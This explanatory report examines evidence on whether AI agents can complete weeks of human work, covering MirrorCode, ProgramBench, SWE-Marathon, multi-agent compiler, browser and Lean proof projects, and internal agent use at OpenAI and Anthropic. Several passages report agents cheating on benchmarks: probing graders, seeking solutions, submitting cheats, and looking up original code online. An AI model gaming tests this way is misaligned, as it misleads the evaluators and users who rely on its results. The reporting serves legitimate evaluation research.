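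More time seldom improved the result. Each of the three models scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as for the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks, and scored higher on only about a quarter. Astra worked about 12 times longer and improved on 23% of tasks. Many of the tasks were short questions that leave little to do once the agent has an answer, so this is weak evidence about large projects. Stopping early did sometimes lower the score. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

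Agents judge time mostly from clues in their own records, such as timestamps and how long each command took. With those clues, Sol's estimates of how long it had worked were typically off by 7%. Without the clues, the estimates were off by a factor of more than five, and most of that error came from runs on science questions. A harness that summarises a long run could presumably remove the same clues, so keeping timestamps in the summary or giving the agent a clock would make sense.

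Only four of the 222 tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, and each agent made a single run at each length. There is therefore still little data on how well agents manage their time over several days.

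## Rebuilding whole programs without help

MirrorCode is the most direct test so far of whether an agent can do weeks of work without human help. Epoch AI developed it with METR, which also helped fund it, and released the full version in June 2026. It has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters and compression software. For each one, an agent has to use a language Epoch AI chooses to write a new program that behaves exactly like the original.

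### The set-up

The agent can run the original program with any input but can't read its code. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, according to Epoch AI. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or download a library that does the job. To rebuild a calendar utility, for example, an agent might run the original for February 1900 and write code that prints the same characters.

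Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. A rebuild passes a test only if it prints exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. The agent solves the task only if its rebuild passes every test. While it works, the agent can score its code on about two thirds of the tests. Epoch AI keeps the rest hidden, so a program that merely stores the expected answers will fail.

Epoch AI also copies the finished code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so that the agent's code can't secretly call it. When Epoch AI told agents to try to cheat, none succeeded.

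The harness is a simple ReAct loop with a command line, a text editor, a scoring tool and compaction. MirrorCode stands out for its budget. Many coding benchmarks allow $1 to $10 of computing per task, according to Epoch AI, while MirrorCode's leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt. That is almost five times as many as Carlini's C compiler project used, if both counted tokens the same way.

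### The gotree rebuild

MirrorCode's best-known result is the rebuild of gotree, a toolkit for working with phylogenetic trees, which show how species or genes are related. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go code. Claude Opus 4.7's run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, so the run cost between 37 cents and $3.14 for each hour the engineer would have worked.

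Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, at costs of $100 to $400. The result therefore doesn't depend on one lucky run. Gotree doesn't count as solved, because the best versions still failed one of the 2,001 tests. That test covers an edge case in a niche command for editing date annotations, so few users would notice the fault.

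An agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. A simple harness can therefore keep an agent working for weeks, but agents have had far less success with the largest programs than with gotree.

### Results by program size

In June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the tested models reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates unique identifiers, but none rebuilt any large ones. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI says the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

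Clark, quoting the MirrorCode paper, writes that Opus 4.7 rebuilt one large program, Apple's configuration language pkl, which has 61,000 lines of code. This seems to contradict The Decoder's report about the large programs. A likely explanation is that the pkl rebuild was only nearly perfect, since the paper also describes gotree as successfully rebuilt.

Across all the models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect rebuild, and another four had a rebuild that passed more than 99% of the tests. Ten of the programs are small, so at least seven of the 17 were medium or large. Agents did worst on ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and an email authentication library. Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty. For example, qsv_select only selects and reorders table columns but is listed at 87,000 lines, presumably because that figure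 covers the whole toolkit it belongs to.

A higher token limit might help agents rebuild the hardest programs. In April, Epoch AI reported that agents were still making progress when they reached their token limits, and that Opus 4.6 would plausibly solve pkl with more tokens, according to Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026). A newer model later rebuilt pkl, which is consistent with this, but the success may be due to the model rather than the extra tokens.

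Epoch AI has since set up a regularly updated leaderboard with different rules:

| | MirrorCode paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages for the rebuild | Six for small and medium programs | Two, generally Go and Ada |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except on large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

Leaving out the small programs makes the leaderboard much harder. If the June score is a simple average over all 25 programs and Opus 4.7 always solved the ten small ones, its 56% is equivalent to solving 14 programs, including only four of the 15 larger ones, a rate of 27%. A newer model that scores 45% on the leaderboard could therefore be much better than Opus 4.7 was in June. Ada, which has relatively little public code for models to learn from, probably makes the leaderboard harder still, while the larger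 token budget makes it easier. The time limit would have stopped the 19-day run after a week.

### Whether the rebuilds amount to weeks of work

The gotree rebuild would be only modestly longer than the longest tasks in METR's early-2026 suite if it took two weeks, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, but far longer if it took 17 weeks.

The bigger difficulty is that a running program provides an exact target. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) compare running the original program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command. Running the program gives an exact answer immediately, whereas a product manager may be busy, unsure or wrong, and may later change their mind. People spend much of their time on a new product deciding what it should do, and MirrorCode leaves that work out.

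The agent has to work out which questions to ask. Clark thinks this ability to explore an unfamiliar system and reproduce it may matter more than the coding. Requiring an exact match also makes the task harder than most client work, because few clients want every odd error message preserved.

A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter objected that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little overall design, so agents can build them in small pieces. The objection fits gotree but is less convincing for pkl, because the parts of a programming language have to work together.

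### Whether the models had seen the code

An agent that remembers gotree's open-source code from its training has an advantage over an engineer who is new to the program. It might be fairer to compare the agent with an engineer who had once read the code, and who would presumably need less than 2 to 17 weeks.

Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results but can't rule out that it helped. Epoch AI expects the ability to carry over to code models have never seen.

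This is reasonable evidence against simple copying, but weaker evidence against a model remembering how a program works and writing that logic in new code. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) study this kind of recall by comparing a model that has been exposed to certain code with an earlier version that hasn't. They point out that a check for copied text can miss it, because two pieces of code can do the same thing without sharing much text.

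In another test on ProgramBench, their collection of program-rebuilding tasks, Yang and colleagues made models write each program in a different language from the original, so that they couldn't just recite its code. The scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 fell noticeably, while those of three GPT models rose by 4.2% each. The Claude models may have done worse because they had relied on memory, or just because they were weaker in the new languages. The GPT models' gains suggest that the choice of language itself affects scores. Neither result rules out that models remembered a program's logic and translated it. A cleaner test would use programs written after the models' training data ended.

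### Two hundred programs and no solutions

ProgramBench, which a team mostly from Meta released in May 2026, closely resembles MirrorCode but produced a very different result. Its 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. None of the nine models solved any of them. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%).

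FFmpeg and SQLite are enormous, but they don't explain the zero. The median ProgramBench program has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree, and the smallest has 212. The two benchmarks differ more in what the agents had to work with:

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can run | About two thirds | None |
| Limits in the original study | 1 billion tokens, except on large programs | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
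| Cost for Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |
| Programs solved at least once | 17 of 25 | 0 of 200 |

Opus 4.7 spent about 66 times as much on gotree as on an average ProgramBench task. Yang and colleagues argue that the limits they set didn't hold the models back, because agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of the runs. Raising the limits alone would have made little difference to most of those runs. But stopping early doesn't show that an agent could do no better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 typically used only 17 commands per program and wrote nearly all of its code in a single step.

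The hidden tests are probably a large part of the reason. In MirrorCode, an agent can run the scoring tool before stopping and see, for example, that 40 tests still fail. In ProgramBench, it has to invent its own tests and can easily conclude that the program works when it doesn't. Separating this effect from the budget's would require running the same programs with and without visible tests, with the same budget for each run.

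Some of the tests may also be unfair. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critique of the benchmark, reports that the tests for seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences, use two commands missing from the documentation given to the agent. Yang and colleagues say they audited all 200 tasks and found no tests of undocumented commands, so if the critique is correct, they missed these two. A program counts as unsolved if it fails a single test, so one undocumented command is enough to make success nearly impossible. But faults like this would explain the score of zero only if practically every task had one.

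At least one task is possible. On 12 May, less than a week after the paper's date, its co-author Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first program. It did so at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python.

Some later scores are hard to interpret because the listed model may not have done the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 diverted all of its ProgramBench work to a less capable model. A score listed under Fable 5 is therefore weak evidence of Fable 5's ability.

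A rebuild could pass the tests and still differ from the original in other ways. Among ProgramBench rebuilds that passed at least three quarters of their tests, the median had 1,173 lines of code in three files, while the originals had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Shorter code can be better, but the agents also wrote longer functions and put most of the code in one place, which may make the program harder for a team to maintain. ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory use, so a rebuild could pass and still run far more slowly than the original.

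### Weeks-long tasks with a few hours to finish

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set agents a wider range of large projects. They built 20 tasks that they estimate would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours, or one to ten working weeks. The tasks include writing a C compiler, building a working copy of the messaging service Slack, and rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing large groups of servers, in the language Rust. Desai and colleagues tried each of 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every task, and none succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

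The agents had between two and ten hours per task and didn't know the limit. The gotree rebuild took 14 hours, longer than any of these tasks allowed. Running out of time was the main cause of 31% of the failures that Desai and colleagues classified, so the scores probably understate what the agents could do with several days.

The evidence is less clear on how much more time would help. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by tokens used, the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the fifth that used the fewest. In some long runs, agents kept repeating the same action, in one case 877 times in a row. Agents that find a good approach finish early and stuck ones keep going, so the lower success rate doesn't mean that extra tokens do harm. But these results do suggest that a better approach would have helped many of the slow runs more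 than extra time.

Judging from the records, better testing by the agent could have exposed the fault before submission in 524 of the 526 classified failures. Most of the tasks include some visible tests, but the final tests are stricter, so agents had to look for faults that the visible tests didn't catch.

Agents also tried to cheat, by probing the grader or looking for the solution, in 13.8% of the 1,300 attempts, and they submitted work containing a clear cheat in 10.2%. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its attempts and Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The graders rejected every cheat that Desai and colleagues identified, although other cheats may have left no trace.

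Program-rebuilding tests are especially vulnerable to cheating because models can often find the original code online. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access, a panel of language-model judges flagged three of them for cheating on 20 to 36% of the tasks, usually for looking up the original code. Cutting off internet access helps but doesn't eliminate cheating. Snorkel AI (2026), which makes a different coding benchmark, notes that the ProgramBench team later reported cheating even when agents were offline.

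### Products built from a written description

*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without giving them an original program to run. An agent starts with an empty folder and a written specification for a product modelled on a well-known one, such as Shopify, Notion or the scheduling service Calendly. The specification describes in detail how other software should communicate with the product but leaves its internal design to the agent. Eight models each attempted all 12 products three times.

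In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, passing 74% of the checks on average, while the weakest model passed 27%. MirrorCode's 56% counts only perfect rebuilds, so the better comparison is with its failed attempts, which typically passed at least 90% of their tests. By that standard, the best model's products were less complete than a typical failed rebuild. One plausible reason is that the agents had no original program to work from, but they also couldn't see the tests, and the products involve web interfaces and many simultaneous users, which command-line programs mostly don't.

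Half of each score comes from automatic tests of the underlying software and half from a second agent that tries to use the product in a browser. The two results can differ widely. GPT-5.5's version of HubSpot, a system for managing customers, passed about 85% of the software tests but only 14% of the browser checks, because users couldn't reach many of the features GPT-5.5 had built.

Chauhan and colleagues conclude that agents can build the standard parts of a product but struggle with the feature that makes it worth using. Across all the models, the Calendly copies passed 84% of the tests in their best category and 33% of the scheduling tests. The Shopify copies passed 72% of the tests in their best category and 8% of those for handling several purchases at once. These pairs exaggerate the contrast because they compare the best category with the worst. The averages across all the products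 are a fairer guide. Agents passed 79% of the login tests, 50% of those involving simultaneous actions and 43% of those involving time.

Many of the failures would be serious for a business. In 16 of the 24 attempts to rebuild Calendly, two people could book the same slot, and in 18 the calendar offered appointments during the hour skipped when the clocks go forward. In 22 of the 24 attempts to rebuild Shopify, two customers could both buy the last item in stock, a fault the owner might not discover until the shop was busy.

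## Large projects completed by agents under human direction

The largest results so far come from projects in which people set up many agents and directed them for days or weeks. Four are well documented: a C compiler and a web browser from early 2026, and two very long mathematical proofs that agents later rewrote so that a computer could check every step.

### A compiler and a browser

A C compiler turns programs written in C into instructions a processor can run. Carlini wanted one written from scratch in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel. He specified parts of the design and left the details to 16 copies of Opus 4.6, which had no internet access. They worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

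The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code. It builds Linux for three processor families, compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The compiler relies on GCC for part of Linux on x86, one of those three families. PCs with x86 processors start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code that runs in that mode to 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it hands that part to GCC, which Carlini calls cheating. He also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, for the demonstration because the agents' own were still buggy. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, with limited success, and concluded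 that the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

Carlini wrote the tests, unblocked the agents, and gave some of them special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design as an experienced Rust programmer would. His involvement seems to justify the "Almost" in InfoQ's headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026).

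Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. He was generally impressed, according to software developer Willison's summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner thinks that AI automates the implementation of software, which makes design and stewardship more important, and that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming natural work for AI. Writing a C compiler is close to that kind of work, since many already exist and the agents had a correct one to compare theirs with.

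Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, had agents build a web browser as a test. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes hundreds of agents working at once and producing over a million lines of code and trillions of tokens, roughly a thousand or more times as many tokens as the compiler used. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) puts the number of parallel agents in the thousands. According to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), Cursor's chief executive announced that the agents had run for a week without human intervention and that the browser "kind of works".

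Before that run, Cursor's staff had to find a way to organise the agents. A single agent had failed because the task overwhelmed it, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of one of Cursor's posts. Cursor then let many agents coordinate themselves through shared files, but Plushcap's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that they delayed one another and avoided risky changes. In the design that worked, planning agents created tasks and worker agents carried them out without regard to the wider project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the browser was finished, according to Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026).

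The browser displayed Google's homepage mostly correctly, but Willison noticed a garbled tab name, badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon near one of them. A person would easily spot these faults, so either the judge's standards allowed them or the agents couldn't fix them.

### Two computer-checked proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Like most proofs, it skips steps that experts find obvious, but a proof in Lean has to include every step. Mathematicians expected writing a Lean version to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents did it in 11 days in August 2026, writing 13 million lines of Lean and using about 6 billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

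Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote none of the mathematics, and no Lean beyond a one-line statement of the theorem. People occasionally set priorities, as when Tianyi Peng, the researcher directing the agents, told them to finish an important theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

Peng's larger contribution was probably Prove2Me, which his Columbia University laboratory, DAPLab (2026), had helped to build. Anthropic's first attempts, made without it, failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. On Prove2Me, any agent can split a theorem into smaller ones, and others can look up which pieces are ready to work on. Each piece has its own files, so agents can work at the same time without editing the same text.

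Lean rejects faulty proofs, but it can't detect that the statement an agent is trying to prove is false. Other agents therefore usually checked each statement before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement because it argued that a certain case was fine. Another agent actually computed the case and found a counterexample.

Prove2Me checks each proof separately, treating the smaller theorems it relies on as already proved. So after the run, Anthropic rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project and ran two outside checking programs on it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, also compiled the code and confirmed that it checks out, as he writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Lean itself can have bugs, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes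 one that let a bogus proof of the same theorem pass. Such bugs are a good reason to use several checkers, and one of Anthropic's two was an independent rewrite of Lean's core in another language.

The proof is correct, but the code is poor. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess it, Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files were word-for-word copies of a statement in another file. Over 300 files redeclared the same basic lemma. One upgrade of Lean and its mathematics library forced changes to 26% of the proof files. Many of the famous theorems are proved only in the special cases this argument needs, so other mathematicians can't easily reuse them. Buzzard's project is meant to add general definitions to the shared library and to produce a guide to the modern proof for human readers. He doubts that Anthropic will produce such a guide.

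Buzzard has £1 million in funding for five years and wonders whether Anthropic spent more. The compiler cost about $143 per million output tokens, including the cost of input. At that rate, 6 billion output tokens would cost about $860,000. The two projects used different models and may have had very different input-to-output ratios, so the true cost could easily be several times higher or lower.

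The second proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, is far longer. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them all. The original proof that the list is complete fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version in Lean with 43.1 million lines. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce it, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

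Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups seems to have involved more people than the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics, and shows the initial blueprint the team gave the agents. Even if all 31 had worked full time throughout, their labour would total only about two person-years, excluding any earlier work on the software.

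The agents couldn't simply translate the published proof, because parts of it were wrong. Most of the errors were minor, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. In the most serious case, a 1986 argument relied on a claim that fails for a particular group. Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem that filled the gap, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

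### Many short tasks and a strict checker

| Project | Agents | Running time | Lines of code | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | two weeks | 100,000 | test suites and comparison with GCC |
| Web browser | hundreds or thousands | one week | over 1 million | a judge agent |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | dozens | 11 days | 13 million | Lean |
| Finite simple groups | dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million | Lean |

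None of these projects required a single agent to stay coherent for weeks. If the compiler's 16 agents ran day and night for two weeks, they worked a total of 5,376 hours, an average of less than three hours per session. Each session started with an empty context and relied on notes, tests and existing code. The Fermat agents proved about 2,700 theorems a day. Huxiu reports that Axiom's system split the classification into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, an average of roughly 40 pages of the original proof per smaller task.

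Adding agents speeds up a project only until the order of the work becomes the limit. Suppose that a project takes W hours of work in total, that n agents share it, and that the longest chain of tasks, each of which has to wait for the one before, takes C hours. The running time T is then at least:

T ≥ max(W / n, C)

If a project takes 10,000 hours of work and its longest chain of steps that must be done in order takes 50 hours, 100 agents need at least 100 hours to finish it. A thousand agents need at least 50 hours, even though an equal split would give each only ten hours of work.

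Formal proofs are unusually easy to work on in parallel. An agent can prove a theorem from smaller theorems that nobody has proved yet, as long as someone has stated them precisely, so agents can work on the later and earlier steps of a proof at the same time. On the last evening of the Fermat run, all the remaining theorems were complete within seconds of the last missing piece being proved, because agents had already finished the steps that depended on it. Software teams do something similar when they agree on how two components will communicate before building either. But these agreements are rarely as exact as a statement in Lean, so the components may not fit together.

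Splitting a project also creates more places for it to go wrong. If agents got each of the 29,511 Fermat theorems right 99.9% of the time and nobody checked them, the chance that all of them were right would be:

0.999²⁹⁵¹¹ ≈ 1 in 7 trillion

When a checker quickly rejects wrong work, the agents only have to retry one small piece after an error. The project then fails only if they can't complete some piece or if the plan is wrong.

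In these four cases, results were more dependable when the checker was stricter. Lean rejects proofs with gaps, and both proofs are complete. The compiler's tests were good but limited, and the compiler works on many programs but not all. The browser, which had a judge agent at the end of each cycle, had obvious faults. Four cases are too few to establish this pattern, particularly because the proofs came from later models than the compiler did. The agents also did worse on whatever the checker ignored. The compiler's tests put more weight on correctness than speed, and Lean accepts a valid proof even if the same lemma appears 300 times.

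As in MirrorCode, the agents in all four projects had a known target. Web standards describe what a browser should do, and both theorems already had published proofs, though one needed repair.

### How much the successes prove

These projects show that agents can complete some work that would take a person much longer than a few weeks, at least with a good checker and people to set up the project. It is harder to say how much longer. Buzzard's five-year grant is the closest human baseline, but he promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, and his project has other aims as well. The agents' own time estimates can't replace a human baseline. On the tenth day of the Fermat run, one agent finished a step labelled "weeks" in two hours and sixteen minutes.

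Readers can't calculate a success rate from these projects, because people seldom publish the ones that fail. If four companies succeed, readers see the same four announcements whether five companies tried (an 80% success rate) or 40 did (10%). Companies also choose projects they expect to work, usually ones with a good checker.

The published accounts mention some failures. Cursor's single agent couldn't build a browser, Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat failed, and earlier Claude models couldn't build a compiler that handled large programs. All three examples come from accounts of projects that eventually succeeded, so they don't show how many projects people abandoned.

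Still, routine ability often follows a costly one-off success. If that is happening here, later models should complete similar projects faster and with less help, including projects that nobody picked for a demonstration.

Anthropic tested part of this in November, when 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 proved Fermat's Last Theorem again. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents took 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time, used a third as many output tokens, and wrote a proof one seventh as long. They worked without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. They had only general tools, such as a shared database, and automatic reminders of the time remaining.

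However, the second team had a large head start. Anthropic gave it the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones to prove, the definitions it needed, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a proof. The rerun shows that agents can organise themselves and finish such a project once they have a good outline, but not that they could have produced the outline. When the agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. People solved that problem by building better infrastructure.

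Other formal proofs are better evidence that the ability is spreading. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. Nine days after announcing the classification, Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of roughly 7,500 pages. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes its 16 million lines as a library that other proofs can import, unlike the Fermat proof. Formalising mathematics that people have already written down therefore looks close to routine for specialist teams, although nobody has published how often such attempts fail.

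AI has also progressed quickly on large software projects. In January 2026 Willison predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and within days he wrote that he might have been off by three years. But the evidence of routine success is weaker than in mathematics. Later models have rebuilt whole programs without help in MirrorCode, though gotree, the best-known example, is about a sixth the size of Carlini's compiler. In SWE-Marathon, which also includes a C compiler task, even the best agents failed at least 70% of the time, though they had at most ten hours per task and, unlike Carlini's agents, had nobody to redesign the tests when they got stuck.

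## How much help agents need inside AI companies

Staff at AI companies delegate work to agents every day, and most of this work is messier than the projects chosen for public demonstrations. Records of it include the failures, and some include when a person had to step in. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, in two reports from September and November 2026.

### How OpenAI scores its agents

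OpenAI uses an AI agent to classify its researchers' requests. This classifier estimates how long a person would need for each task and judges whether the agent that attempted it succeeded. OpenAI's September analysis excludes tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and its charts omit any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

These exclusions probably make the agents look better than they are. Agents tend to do better on work that is easy to check, such as fixing a crashed program, than on work that may have no clear outcome, such as finding out why a training method works. The human times are also estimates. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so much of the work may be ordinary engineering. OpenAI says that such success rates are complex to develop and validate.

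OpenAI published its second report on 18 November, with an updated method, so its figures don't continue September's series. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention:

| Estimated human task length | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

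Agents therefore still failed or needed help with about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so the overall success rate was more than twice the rate without help. If that still held in October, agents and people together would have finished over 70% of these tasks, though the share that needed help has probably fallen as models have improved. The count also doesn't distinguish a one-line hint from an hour of joint debugging.

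Results varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to watch a training run for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for running models and serving them to users. Some of this difference may be because the tasks differed in length.

The variation makes the improvement since March harder to interpret, because OpenAI's researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose that researchers asked only for these two kinds of work, and that agents' success rates on them stayed at 79% and 25%. If the share of requests for monitoring rose from a fifth to two fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the models. Something like this may have happened, since September's report lists monitoring among the uses that grew notably between January and August. But it is unlikely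 to explain the whole increase, because the success rate doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other.

Agents have also replaced some of the help that researchers used to get from each other. OpenAI's staff find them particularly good at troubleshooting internal research systems. Posts to one of the main technical support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments.

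### Agent-workdays

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as an agent workday. Until June, the ratio had been below one. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a newer ratio of 5.7 for October, or about 46 hours of running time per researcher per day. Over two thirds of researchers had at least four agents working at once at the peak of an average day.

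An agent that watches a training run overnight adds more than a workday to this total, even if nothing goes wrong and it does almost nothing, so the total doesn't mean that each researcher has the equivalent of 5.7 extra colleagues. Spending is no better as a measure of output. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices in October, 62% more than in September, but OpenAI says a shift to more expensive models could account for part of the increase.

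A survey of 101 people comes closer to measuring what the agents are worth. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to keep frontier agents for three months. If a team of six with agents does as well as a team of ten without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. However, the question was hypothetical, and respondents did not have to work in the smaller team.

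### The "automated research intern"

In October 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had predicted the company would have AI capable of intern-level research by September 2026. OpenAI announced on schedule that it had reached the goal. Its definition of intern-level research includes some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The success rates above stop at eight hours, but METR's logistic curve offers a rough way to extend them. If the geometric middle of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours) represents the whole band, the two are one doubling apart, and the slope is the difference between their log-odds:

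b = ln(0.46 / 0.54) − ln(0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 0.46

With this slope, October's agents would finish about 17% of three-day tasks and 13% of week-long tasks without help. An employee who failed or needed help with five out of six three-day tasks would not seem very independent.

OpenAI's claim is still compatible with these numbers because its definition sets no success rate and allows any amount of direction. Human interns get plenty of direction too. An agent could meet the definition by completing a few multi-day tasks with regular corrections. Of the five things "AI can do weeks of human work" might mean, this is a version of the first for shorter tasks, that agents can complete them at least once, with help allowed.

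OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. That preference can be reasonable even if the success rate is low, because an agent that fails half the time may still be the better choice if it takes an hour and can start again immediately, while an intern needs several days. However, Brown works for the company that sells the model, and he was expressing a preference rather than reporting a measurement.

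Researchers at OpenAI still make most of the decisions about what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output in the September data, although a plan takes far fewer words than the code that implements it. People interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Such a system would need the research judgement that the interviewees found lacking in agents.

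### Who leads the work at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The index measures whether people or AI lead the work, rather than how often requests succeed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most specific level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy.

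In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured kinds of work with full autonomy.

The Rundown AI gives an example of such work, in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The work wouldn't count as fully autonomous, even though the engineer's part might take only a minute. OpenAI might count a similar request as finished without intervention, depending on how it treats approvals, so the two companies' percentages can't be compared directly. The index weights tasks by human working time, which stops thousands of trivial requests from dominating it. But it relies on Claude to rate its own role,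 so the result would be too high if Claude overestimated that role.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If agents do a growing share of Anthropic's research, its models should be improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether they are. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

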